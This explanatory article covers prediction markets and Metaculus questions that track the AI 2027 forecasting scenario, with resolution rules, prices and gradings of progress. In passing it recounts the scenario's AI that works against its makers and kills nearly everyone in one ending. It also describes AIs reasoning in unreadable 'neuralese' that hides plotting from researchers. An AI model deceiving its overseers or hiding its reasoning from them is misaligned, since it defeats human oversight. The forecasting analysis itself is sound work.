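# Prediction markets and forecasting questions that track the AI 2027 scenario

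## What did AI 2027 predict, and how can a forecasting site track it?

AI 2027 is a scenario, a single dated story of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. Five authors published it online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, a policy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and far exceed human ability by the end of that year. The chapters have dates and many include figures, so users of forecasting websites could turn individual sentences into questions with deadlines and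 estimate the probability of each answer.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took more than a year to write. Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024 in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues asked what would happen next, wrote that period, and carried on until the story reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Each chapter is a guess that takes the previous chapter as given, which keeps the story coherent but means an early delay pushes back most of what follows. They give predictive accuracy as their goal, and say that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

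### The schedule

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm leads the field, and its models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. OpenBrain uses each model to build the next one faster. The AI R&D uplift measures how much the models help. At an uplift of 1.5, a week of research with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

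The dates below come from the scenario. A supplement on computing power, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplies the revenue figure.

| Date in the story | Milestone | Figures attached |
|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | "Personal assistant" agents that use a computer appear; they are unreliable and few people use them | 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest datacentres ever and finishes training Agent-1 for internal use | $100 billion spent; a public model, Agent-0, trained with 10^27 arithmetic operations |
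| Early 2026 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1 | Uplift of 1.5; $1 trillion valuation |
| Mid 2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | Almost half of China's AI computing power in one collective |
| Late 2026 | AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches; turmoil for junior software engineers | $45 billion in revenue for 2026; stock market up 30% |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | About 2.5 terabytes, in under two hours |
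| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 200,000 copies; uplift of 4 |
| August or September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher | Uplift of about 50 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | None |

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against its makers. In the "race" ending, they vote 6–4 to continue, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and things turn out well. The December date in the table comes from the race ending. Both endings share the same events before October 2027, so predictions due before then can't be used to distinguish them.

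Some of the dates in the table are less exact than they look. The trillion-dollar valuation is in a footnote to the early 2026 chapter, but the footnote dates it "over the course of 2025". The superhuman AI researcher arrives in August in an appendix and in September in the main story. Agent-1 finishes training in late 2025 in the story and in February 2026 in Dean's supplement. A difference of a month or two can change how a question that closes on 31 December resolves.

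Kokotajlo and colleagues trust their schedule through the end of 2026 much more than the rest. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight trend lines for computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so forecasting errors compound. They think the progress they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

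The scenario depends on the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) quantify this definition in *Timelines Forecast*. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time its best engineer needs. The definition does not include deciding which experiments to run.

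Outsiders could hardly check that, but they can follow the coding time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the longest 80% horizon of any AI was about 15 minutes. In the scenario, it is years long by March 2027.

Whether that is possible depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the central figure in the forecast, ten doublings take 45 months and end in late 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which Jurkovic thought 40% likely, they take 29 months and end in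 August 2027. Lifland's central requirement was far higher, at ten years of work, which would be reached only in spring 2028 even with accelerating doublings. These estimates leave out the help that AI gives to the research, which would make the dates earlier, and the extra work of making the AI cheap and fast, which would make them later.

### The most likely year and the median year

With everything included, that model gave both forecasters a median of 2027 for the SC, meaning even odds that it would exist by then. After they allowed for what the model left out, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a median of 2033. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (AI that can match human experts across the board) was 2027 when the writing of AI 2027 began and 2028 by publication, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI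 timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Readers confused the mode and the median often enough that Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the site in November 2025.

The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. A superhuman coder could not have arrived much before 2026, but it could easily take decades longer than expected. For example, a forecaster might give it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 50% tapering off over later years and no more than 7% in any one of them. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. These numbers are invented, but Lifland's April 2025 forecast had a similar shape, with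 a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

The forecaster in the example could honestly write a story set in 2027 and also give "SC by the end of 2027" a probability of 20%. A market price of 20% would then match the forecaster's own estimate, even though it looks like a rebuke. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, makes a similar point by describing the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He also admitted that the date stayed partly because changing it would have been annoying. The scenario's name is a little awkward, since its authors thought SC would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

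The story's details are even less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the specific goals it gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, and that any other specific guess would also have been unlikely. Choosing the most likely event at every step would have produced a story with far too few shocks. His example is a shocking event with a 3% chance each month, which probably won't happen in any given month but has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. Lifland and his coauthors should therefore expect individual milestones to have low probabilities. Questions about the broad trend are more informative, such as how capable AI systems are, how much money they bring in, and how much they speed up research.

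### From a sentence to a question

Manifold is a play-money market. Anyone with an account can open a question. The creator writes the resolution criteria, which are the rules that decide the answer, and usually settles the question too. Traders spend a site currency on YES or NO shares. A YES share pays one unit if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 0.70 can be read as a 70% probability. Traders who think the true chance is higher expect to gain by buying YES, which pushes the price up. The system is quick and open, but a question may attract only a few traders, and one person usually decides ambiguous cases.

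Metaculus users make forecasts without trading or staking money. They can propose questions, but staff edit them before they open and settle them afterwards. Each user enters a probability, or a probability distribution when the answer is a date or a quantity. The site combines these into a community prediction, normally a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters earn points under a logarithmic rule that penalizes overconfidence heavily. On a yes/no question, someone who stays at 90% throughout scores about +85 if the event happens and about −232 if it does not, while someone who stays at 50% scores zero either way.

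Revenue is a good example of how a prediction becomes a forecasting question. Dean projects revenue of $45 billion for the leading AI company in 2026, extrapolating from OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and roughly $4 billion in 2024. A user added this projection as an answer in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), where it stood at 70% on 7 March 2026. The projection already included a threshold, but almost everything else needed a ruling.

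OpenBrain is fictional, so the market's creator defined it as the leading American AI company at the time. The creator also took "late 2026" to mean the end of the year. When a trader asked what would happen if the leader were a division of a much larger firm, the creator answered in July 2025 that only revenue from AI services would count, as shown by internal revenue reports. Another trader asked whether the $45 billion meant revenue for the calendar year or the annualised rate in December. In October 2025 the creator chose the calendar year, after asking three chatbots, which all gave that answer.

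The result can depend on whether the $45 billion is read as calendar-year revenue or as an annualised rate at year-end. Dean forecasts that revenue will grow about 3.2-fold in 2026. A company that grew smoothly at that pace and reached an annualised $45 billion on 31 December would have taken in only about $27 billion over the year. It would meet the forecast on the annualised reading but miss it by about $18 billion on the calendar-year reading. Dean complicates the choice by also forecasting an annualised rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, which is consistent with $45 billion for the year only if nearly all the growth comes early. The calendar-year reading is still the better one, because the supplement lists $45 billion as annual revenue.

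Other predictions change more when they become forecasting questions. In the scenario, AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches by late 2026. No one can test that directly, so the question's creator instead required an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different and probably harder standard, since junior engineers do plenty that no degree covers. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) departs further from the scenario. It is based on a chart on the scenario's website that rates AI coding above every living person in January 2027. Nine days after the scenario came out, the market's creator clarified that an AI agent would have to completely replace any human developer in all technical work, including system design and monitoring. The scenario doesn't claim that much for January 2027.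 Even in March 2027, with the SC running, OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they have skills the AIs lack.

Some claims in AI 2027 never become forecasting questions. The creator of the late 2026 market left out datacentre spending and power use, unsure whether anyone could verify them, and ruled out in advance any question about whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1 helping with its research. Hidden help of that kind is central to the scenario's plot. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 to the public, and the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027, when someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

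## Which questions were opened, and what did they show?

### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The Manifold question on late 2026 has five answers, and traders price each one separately. It had 44 traders on 13 October 2025 and 61 on 7 March 2026, by which time only one price had moved far.

| Answer | 13 October 2025 | 7 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company takes in $45 billion in 2026 | 70% | 70% |
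| Mainstream view of AI shifts from passing hype to "the next big thing" | 67% | 62% |
| Public model trained with 10^27 operations by the end of 2025 | 57% | 28% |
| AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches | 45% | 48% |
| Chinese Communist Party nationalises AI research | 13% | 9% |

The answer whose price fell was about computing power. Its deadline was 31 December 2025, but the creator still hadn't settled it in March. AI companies rarely publish how much computation went into a model, and as 2025 ended the creator was asking traders for evidence on either side. From January onwards, the price reflected traders' guesses about whether a training run had already happened and how the creator would rule if nobody could show that it had.

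One way around this is to name a judge in advance. Another creator on Manifold offered an option on a training run of more than 5 × 10^27 operations, to be settled by an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch's estimate could be wrong, but traders know whose number will count. The scenario's threshold also looked much more likely with a later deadline. In December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 81% that an American organisation would train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. That question doesn't require a public release and had different forecasters, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that forecasters doubted the scenario's date more than the milestone.

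The revenue price was 70% on both dates, even though the creator chose the stricter calendar-year reading between them, on 22 October. Traders may have assumed the calendar year all along, or good news about revenue may have offset the stricter rule.

The other three answers depend on judgement. The creator defined the shift in the mainstream view only by quoting the scenario's sentence about it. A trader asked why the claim about the computer science degree was not already true, and the creator replied that companies were experimenting with replacing junior engineers but the results were contested. A price near 50% may therefore reflect uncertainty about when people will agree, as well as about what AI can do.

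A different creator on Manifold covered the scenario's predictions for mid and late 2025. YES required any two of the following:

- AI agents that could carry out tasks with several steps, either as public "personal assistants" or inside companies
- prices above $100 a month for leading agents from at least two major providers
- a leading company building datacentres for models trained with more than ten times GPT-4's computing power

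The creator ruled that all three had happened and settled the question YES. This was apparently within weeks of the scenario's publication, since the newest events in the explanation are from April 2025. For the agents, the explanation cites OpenAI's Operator, which could order groceries and book flights. For the prices, it cites OpenAI's $200 monthly plan and a new Anthropic plan at $100 or $200. For the datacentres, it cites Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others.

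This result provides almost no evidence about how well AI 2027 predicted events. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, and the companies announced Stargate the same month. On the creator's reading, two of the three conditions were true before AI 2027 came out on 3 April, so the answer was YES from the first day. The creator also ruled generously on datacentres, inferring the size of the future models mostly from the size of the investment.

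### Several attempts at one benchmark

In a footnote, AI 2027 makes a much more precise prediction for 2025, that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, the AI must write a fix that passes the project's tests. The best actual score was 74.5%, by the authors' own count.

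Some defenders of the scenario preferred a higher figure, the 83.86% that OpenAI reported for its codex-1 model in May 2025. The model had eight attempts at each problem, which a Manifold question on the benchmark did not allow. The defenders replied that the footnote was about coding agents, which can try again when something fails.

The number of attempts greatly affects the measured success rate. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem only one time in five would succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. But it might not be able to identify which of the eight answers was right. Someone using the model to fix software would have to work that out, so codex-1's figure overstates the success rate that person would get.

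Anthropic's scores from the same month come from a method closer to how an agent might work. Its system also made several attempts, but then used software to choose one to submit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% this way and Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4%. Counting these scores seems a fair reading of the footnote, as long as the extra attempts cost less than an engineer would. On that reading, the best score was about five points short of 85%, and the other methods of counting also gave scores below 85%.

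### Better than every living programmer

The Manifold question that bears most directly on the scenario's central claim is whether AI will surpass all living humans in coding by January 2027. It stood at 32% on 1 July 2025, with 35 traders, and at 40% on 2 August, with 38. By 11 June 2026 it had fallen to 8%, with 54 traders, according to Accrue's *Richard Branman*, a third-party listing of the creator's markets. The question was still open then, and the creator is due to settle it on 1 February 2027.

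Part of that fall would have happened even if nobody had become more pessimistic, because the time left shrank from 18 months to under eight. If the chance of success were the same every month, 40% over 18 months would become about 20% over the time remaining in June, leaving only the drop from 20% to 8% to explain. Traders probably thought success was more likely near the end of the period than at the start, in which case the passing of time explains less of the fall.

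The price is also a poor guide to when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. Under the original criteria, the answer is NO if a person can do even one economically valuable coding task that AI can't. A single unsaturated benchmark could provide such a task. The SC only has to match the best engineer's coding and finish tasks much faster on average, so the answer could still be NO after an SC exists if there were one unusual task it couldn't do. The deadline also falls before March 2027, when the SC appears in the scenario.

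The question is also looser than the scenario's definition of the SC, so neither a YES nor a NO would settle whether the SC had arrived. The creator set no requirement for speed or cost, and exempted technical work specific to AI research, even though speeding up that research is why the SC matters in the scenario. One trader pointed out that the question could easily resolve YES without AI setting off an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AI improves AI.

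### One author's timeline and another's takeaways

Another trader created the Manifold question *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* It would resolve YES if Kokotajlo publicly said that language models released after 3 April 2025 had lengthened his timeline to AGI. The creator would accept a statement that the models had "slightly influenced" his timeline, but not that they had "just barely" done so. A longer timeline for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan, would count as NO, and conflicting statements would void the question.

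The market's price was 90% on 15 December 2025, with 20 traders. A trader had found a post in which Kokotajlo, replying to news of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, wrote that the authors' timelines were now "a bit longer still". He didn't say in that sentence that model releases were the cause. The high price suggests that traders expected the market's creator to accept the post anyway.

Kokotajlo's later median for AGI would distort the answer to a question about 2027, and most of the other questions have this problem. This one doesn't, because its creator wanted to know whether the new models would be worse than Kokotajlo expected. However, the evidence is one man's opinion. The question also can't show how much his forecast moved, since a delay of three months would count the same as a delay of three years.

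Two further questions are labelled "ACX, AI 2027 #4" and "#5". ACX is Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, and the creator of #5 names one of its posts as the source. Both numbers match the headings in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where Alexander listed what he had learned from working on the scenario. The fourth heading is about open-source AI and the fifth is about how AIs communicate. He warned that the takeaways were his own opinions and that the other authors didn't necessarily endorse them.

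His fourth takeaway is that the best open-source models will stay one or two years behind the leading companies' models. The intelligence explosion in the scenario takes about that long, so open-source AI would be too weak to act as a check on superintelligence. The Manifold market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* stood at 75% on 19 April 2026, with 16 traders and an end date in 2030.

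One trader there objected that no such gap had existed since 2023. In that trader's view, Meta's open model Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, matched a version of GPT-4 from about eight months earlier, and the open model DeepSeek R1 was only about four and a half months behind. Another trader read "one year" as approximate and noted that companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. If that delay counts, the true gap is wider than it appears in public comparisons, but outsiders can't measure it. The first trader has the better reading, because the question's wording is "at least one year". A price of 75% is hard to reconcile with that trader's figures unless others expected a looser ruling or a widening gap.

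The fifth takeaway concerns "neuralese". Today's models usually reason in written language that people can read. In one branch of the scenario, AIs instead think and communicate in the numbers that neural networks use internally. This is faster and richer than English, but researchers can no longer check whether the AIs are plotting against them. On 4 November 2025, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* gave an 86% chance that a leading model used by millions would think in neuralese by the end of 2030. On 1 February 2026, the chance was 70%, with 22 traders.

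The creator's rule is broader than Alexander's idea. The question would probably resolve YES for a model whose reasoning began as readable English and became unintelligible through training. The creator admitted that the boundary was fuzzy and planned to defer to Alexander if he wrote about the subject again. Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, would then be judging a prediction taken from his own post.

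### The Metaculus series

Metaculus opened its own set of questions on 12 June 2025. ChristianWilliams (2025) announced in *Forecast AI 2027* that the series would test the scenario's claims about AI capabilities, the race between countries and growing government oversight. He thanked the scenario's authors for their input and invited forecasters to suggest questions on anything missing. The authors' input should have made the questions less likely to misrepresent the scenario, but it also gave the authors some influence over how their own claims would be tested.

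One question that opened that day also concerns neuralese and probably belongs to the series. By August 2025, 13 people had made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Their median date for a public release was 19 June 2027. The middle half of the community's distribution ran from September 2026 to September 2028, and about 10% of the full distribution fell after the start of 2030.

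In the scenario, OpenBrain adopts the technique in March 2027 for its own use. The median forecast of these 13 people put a public release three months later, very close to the scenario's schedule. The Manifold price of 86% in November 2025 was similar to the 90% that the Metaculus forecasters gave to a release before 2030, but the two are only roughly comparable because the Manifold rule also covers models whose English has become unreadable.

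Metaculus also has two much older questions that are not about AI 2027 but have far more forecasters. In one, forecasters predict the date of the first "weakly general" AI, which must pass tests including a Turing test, school mathematics and an old video game. The other requires harder tests, including a longer Turing test and assembling a model car.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
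|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The first date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which had 1,554 forecasters before the scenario existed. Over the next 18 months, the median forecast moved 18 months later, so it still put weakly general AI about two years away. Between Metaculus' June figures and its later ones, the median for weakly general AI then moved earlier by almost ten months, and the median for general AI by more than two years.

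In June 2026 forecasters appeared to be drifting away from the scenario, but a few months later they appeared to be moving toward it. Even the later medians don't match the scenario's pace, though. Forecasters expected a gap of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a middle range from about eight months to almost ten years. The scenario takes only nine months to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence, and an SC is more advanced than a weakly general AI.

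### How far to trust the prices

The Manifold prices come from very few people and very small bets. On the coding question, a purchase of ten mana, Manifold's currency, moved the price from 39% to 45%. Ten mana was worth about ten cents at the 2023 exchange rate. In May 2026, an automated trader spent 78 mana on a question about whether a leading AI company would report the theft of a model's weights before 2027, which lowered the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. One person could easily have caused differences of three to five points, like most of those in the late 2026 question.

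Small bets can carry information. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a market that rose in May 2023 before researchers and company leaders published a joint warning about extinction from AI. One well-known user who worked on AI kept buying YES with bets of about $3, and other traders kept pushing the price back down. Then a second person began buying, and both buyers turned out to have inside information. Employees of AI companies could move prices on the AI 2027 questions in the same way, but other traders would struggle at the time to tell them from enthusiasts.

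Bets also depend on whoever settles the question. In June 2026, Accrue listed five markets by the creator of the coding question. Two had closed, and none had been resolved. Manifold's question creators answer traders in public, so people can at least see a rule change and trade on it. On the coding question, one trader agreed with the stricter standard but said it differed from what the original criteria had implied. Anyone who had already bought YES was left with a bet that was harder to win. Metaculus reduces this risk by having staff edit and settle the questions.

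Forecasting questions can't be resolved on information that companies keep secret. For example, the stolen-weights question resolves YES only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a theft. If a company never noticed the theft, or kept quiet about it, the answer would be NO. The question stood at 41% in May 2026. This is an estimate of the chance of a disclosed theft, and the chance of any theft could be much higher.

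Another problem is specific to questions about dangerous AI. One trader bought NO on the coding question with the comment "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." If a YES outcome makes winnings worthless, it makes sense to bet on NO whatever the probability of YES. Suppose traders think YES has a probability *p*, but expect winnings to be worth only a fraction *v* as much if it happens. They break even on a YES share at a price of *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 40% and *v* at a quarter, the price would be about 14%, far below the traders' own estimate of the probability.

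There is little sign that this happened. The price was 32% and then 40% in the weeks after that comment, which is high if people had no reason to bet YES. Play money may help. Traders can't spend mana on much in any future, so they presumably bet for fun or to be proved right, and someone who expects disaster can still enjoy having predicted it. Even in the scenario, most people live for years after AI overtakes the best programmers, so winners would have plenty of time to collect.

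## How closely have events kept to the scenario's schedule?

Through 2025 and the first half of 2026, events mostly followed AI 2027's story, but more slowly. In November 2026, its authors concluded that AI was speeding up its own development as much as it does five months later in the scenario. The two findings use different kinds of measurement, so they could both be true.

### The authors' first grading

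AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) turns 15 numerical predictions into pace multipliers. A pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 to $500 billion in October, six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after two or three months, so the real valuation rose at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace. Lifland later put the figure at 44% in a comment on Steve Newman's blog, Second Thoughts.

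| Measure | What happened by the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | OpenAI reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation | OpenAI reached $500 billion about four months late | 44% |
| 80% coding time horizon | Close to the path that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 104% |
| AI R&D uplift | About what the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 17% |
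| Computing power | Growing as predicted, except perhaps for the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The overall score depends on how the predictions are grouped. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power. The authors preferred to average within each category first to keep computing power from dominating. This gave 58–66%, and their headline figure was roughly 65%. They reasoned that most of the uncertainty about AI's future concerns what a given amount of computing power can achieve, which the other categories track more directly.

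The time horizon also has a lower score of 66%, which measures the speed of real progress against the curve in the original graph. An error made that curve too steep, so anyone who relied on it would have expected much faster progress. The 104% score uses a corrected curve and is the better guide to whether March 2027 is still plausible.

The 17% for uplift is the most misleading number in the grading. Newman, who argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, took it to mean that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario's starting estimate had been too high. Real uplift grew at close to the expected rate, but by the end of 2025 it had only reached roughly the level assumed for April, so it had barely advanced along the scenario's timeline. Newman corrected his post, but he was still partly right, since AI was helping researchers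 less than predicted.

Evidence on how much AI speeds up research was also limited. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. But Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI made their coding about twice as fast. Even if they were right, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because computing power still limits experiments.

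A multiplier can also stretch the rest of the schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusted their dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

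### The story without the numbers

The authors also compared the text of the 2025 chapters with events and judged most of it to be on schedule. Agents that use a computer appeared in mid-2025 and few people used them, as predicted. Specialised coding agents did better, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year. Other passages were easy to get right, such as the account of companies training models to follow a written specification, which was already true when the scenario came out, as the authors acknowledged.

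AI 2027 overestimated the leading company's advantage. Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. A company with a smaller lead can't slow down as much without being overtaken.

They also acknowledged a possible counterexample. In the scenario, by late 2025 there are no longer incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". They thought that Grok's behaviour was partly prompted and partly autonomous, and a footnote in the scenario excludes things that users prompt an AI to say. The prediction should probably still count as a miss, because the footnote doesn't cover the autonomous part.

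### The August grading and the moving forecasts

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. Some of that increase was real, since revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up by the spring. But the update also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench score that had fallen short, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The difference between the two headline figures therefore doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up.

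In the August grading, the scenario's largest error was about public attention. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought people were plainly paying more attention to AI than a year earlier. The scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", also did badly. The AI Futures Project saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The gap between the best Chinese and American models was roughly seven months, close to the predicted six. But the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had security as good as OpenBrain's, which by that point in the scenario protects against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees.

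Their forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC) moved more than the grades did. AC is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a slightly easier standard than the superhuman coder. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier over the course of 2026.

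| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would require, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

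By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was then making coding twice as fast and that AC would correspond to 20 times as fast. The simplest version of the method assumes that the speedup's excess over 1 grows exponentially. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. His median was earlier, partly because the full model also includes AI's help with the research.

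The August forecasts differed much more than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, their colleague at the AI Futures Project, had a median of January 2029. All three forecasts assumed that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The authors had been unclear about this assumption before, so clarifying it could account for some of the change since the spring.

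### Other people's scorecards

An earlier check by an outsider found progress closer to schedule than the authors' own check did. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress about one month behind the scenario, because everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. That is five months of scenario progress in six months, or a pace of about 83%. The check relied on judging whether each event had happened, and these were the easiest predictions to verify.

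Newman's spring 2026 essay accepted the authors' 65% and asked whether rapid progress on benchmarks would carry over to the rest of the economy. He argued that businesses find it difficult to integrate AI into their work. Lifland answered that such anecdotes mattered little because revenue was growing so fast. Newman replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, then around $60 billion a year, was extraordinary for such a young technology but still low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied. Both have a point, since fast revenue growth shows that businesses are finding uses for AI but not that AI can replace a whole job.

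AI Digest's annual forecasting survey tested forecasters' predictions rather than the scenario's. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
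|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

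AI 2027 and these forecasters both overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. The forecasters were far less accurate than AI 2027 on revenue. Their median for three companies was below AI 2027's $18 billion for one, although AI 2027 came out later and the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure.

The survey also asked whether AI would reach higher levels on OpenAI's official scale of risks. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three happened. These forecasts have a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, but the weapons forecast was clearly too low.

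Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later, so people could forecast 2025 accurately and still disagree completely about 2027.

### The figures for the end of 2026

According to the AI Futures Project, the leading company in the scenario ends 2026 with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Lifland later put the December valuation at $3 trillion.

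Revenue was on course to pass its target. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion in the spring, the larger had at least $30 billion. In August, the authors expected Anthropic's revenue to keep growing five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold annual growth, a company with $30 billion would reach $55 billion in under five months, well before the end of December.

The valuation target is harder to reach. The scenario values the leading company at $1 trillion in April 2026. Private trading that spring valued both OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above that, although OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion. To reach the target, the leader would then have had to become two and a half to three times more valuable in about eight months. One reader of Newman's post guessed $2 trillion for the end of the year, which Lifland called reasonable. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public,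 so the stock market will set at least one of the two valuations.

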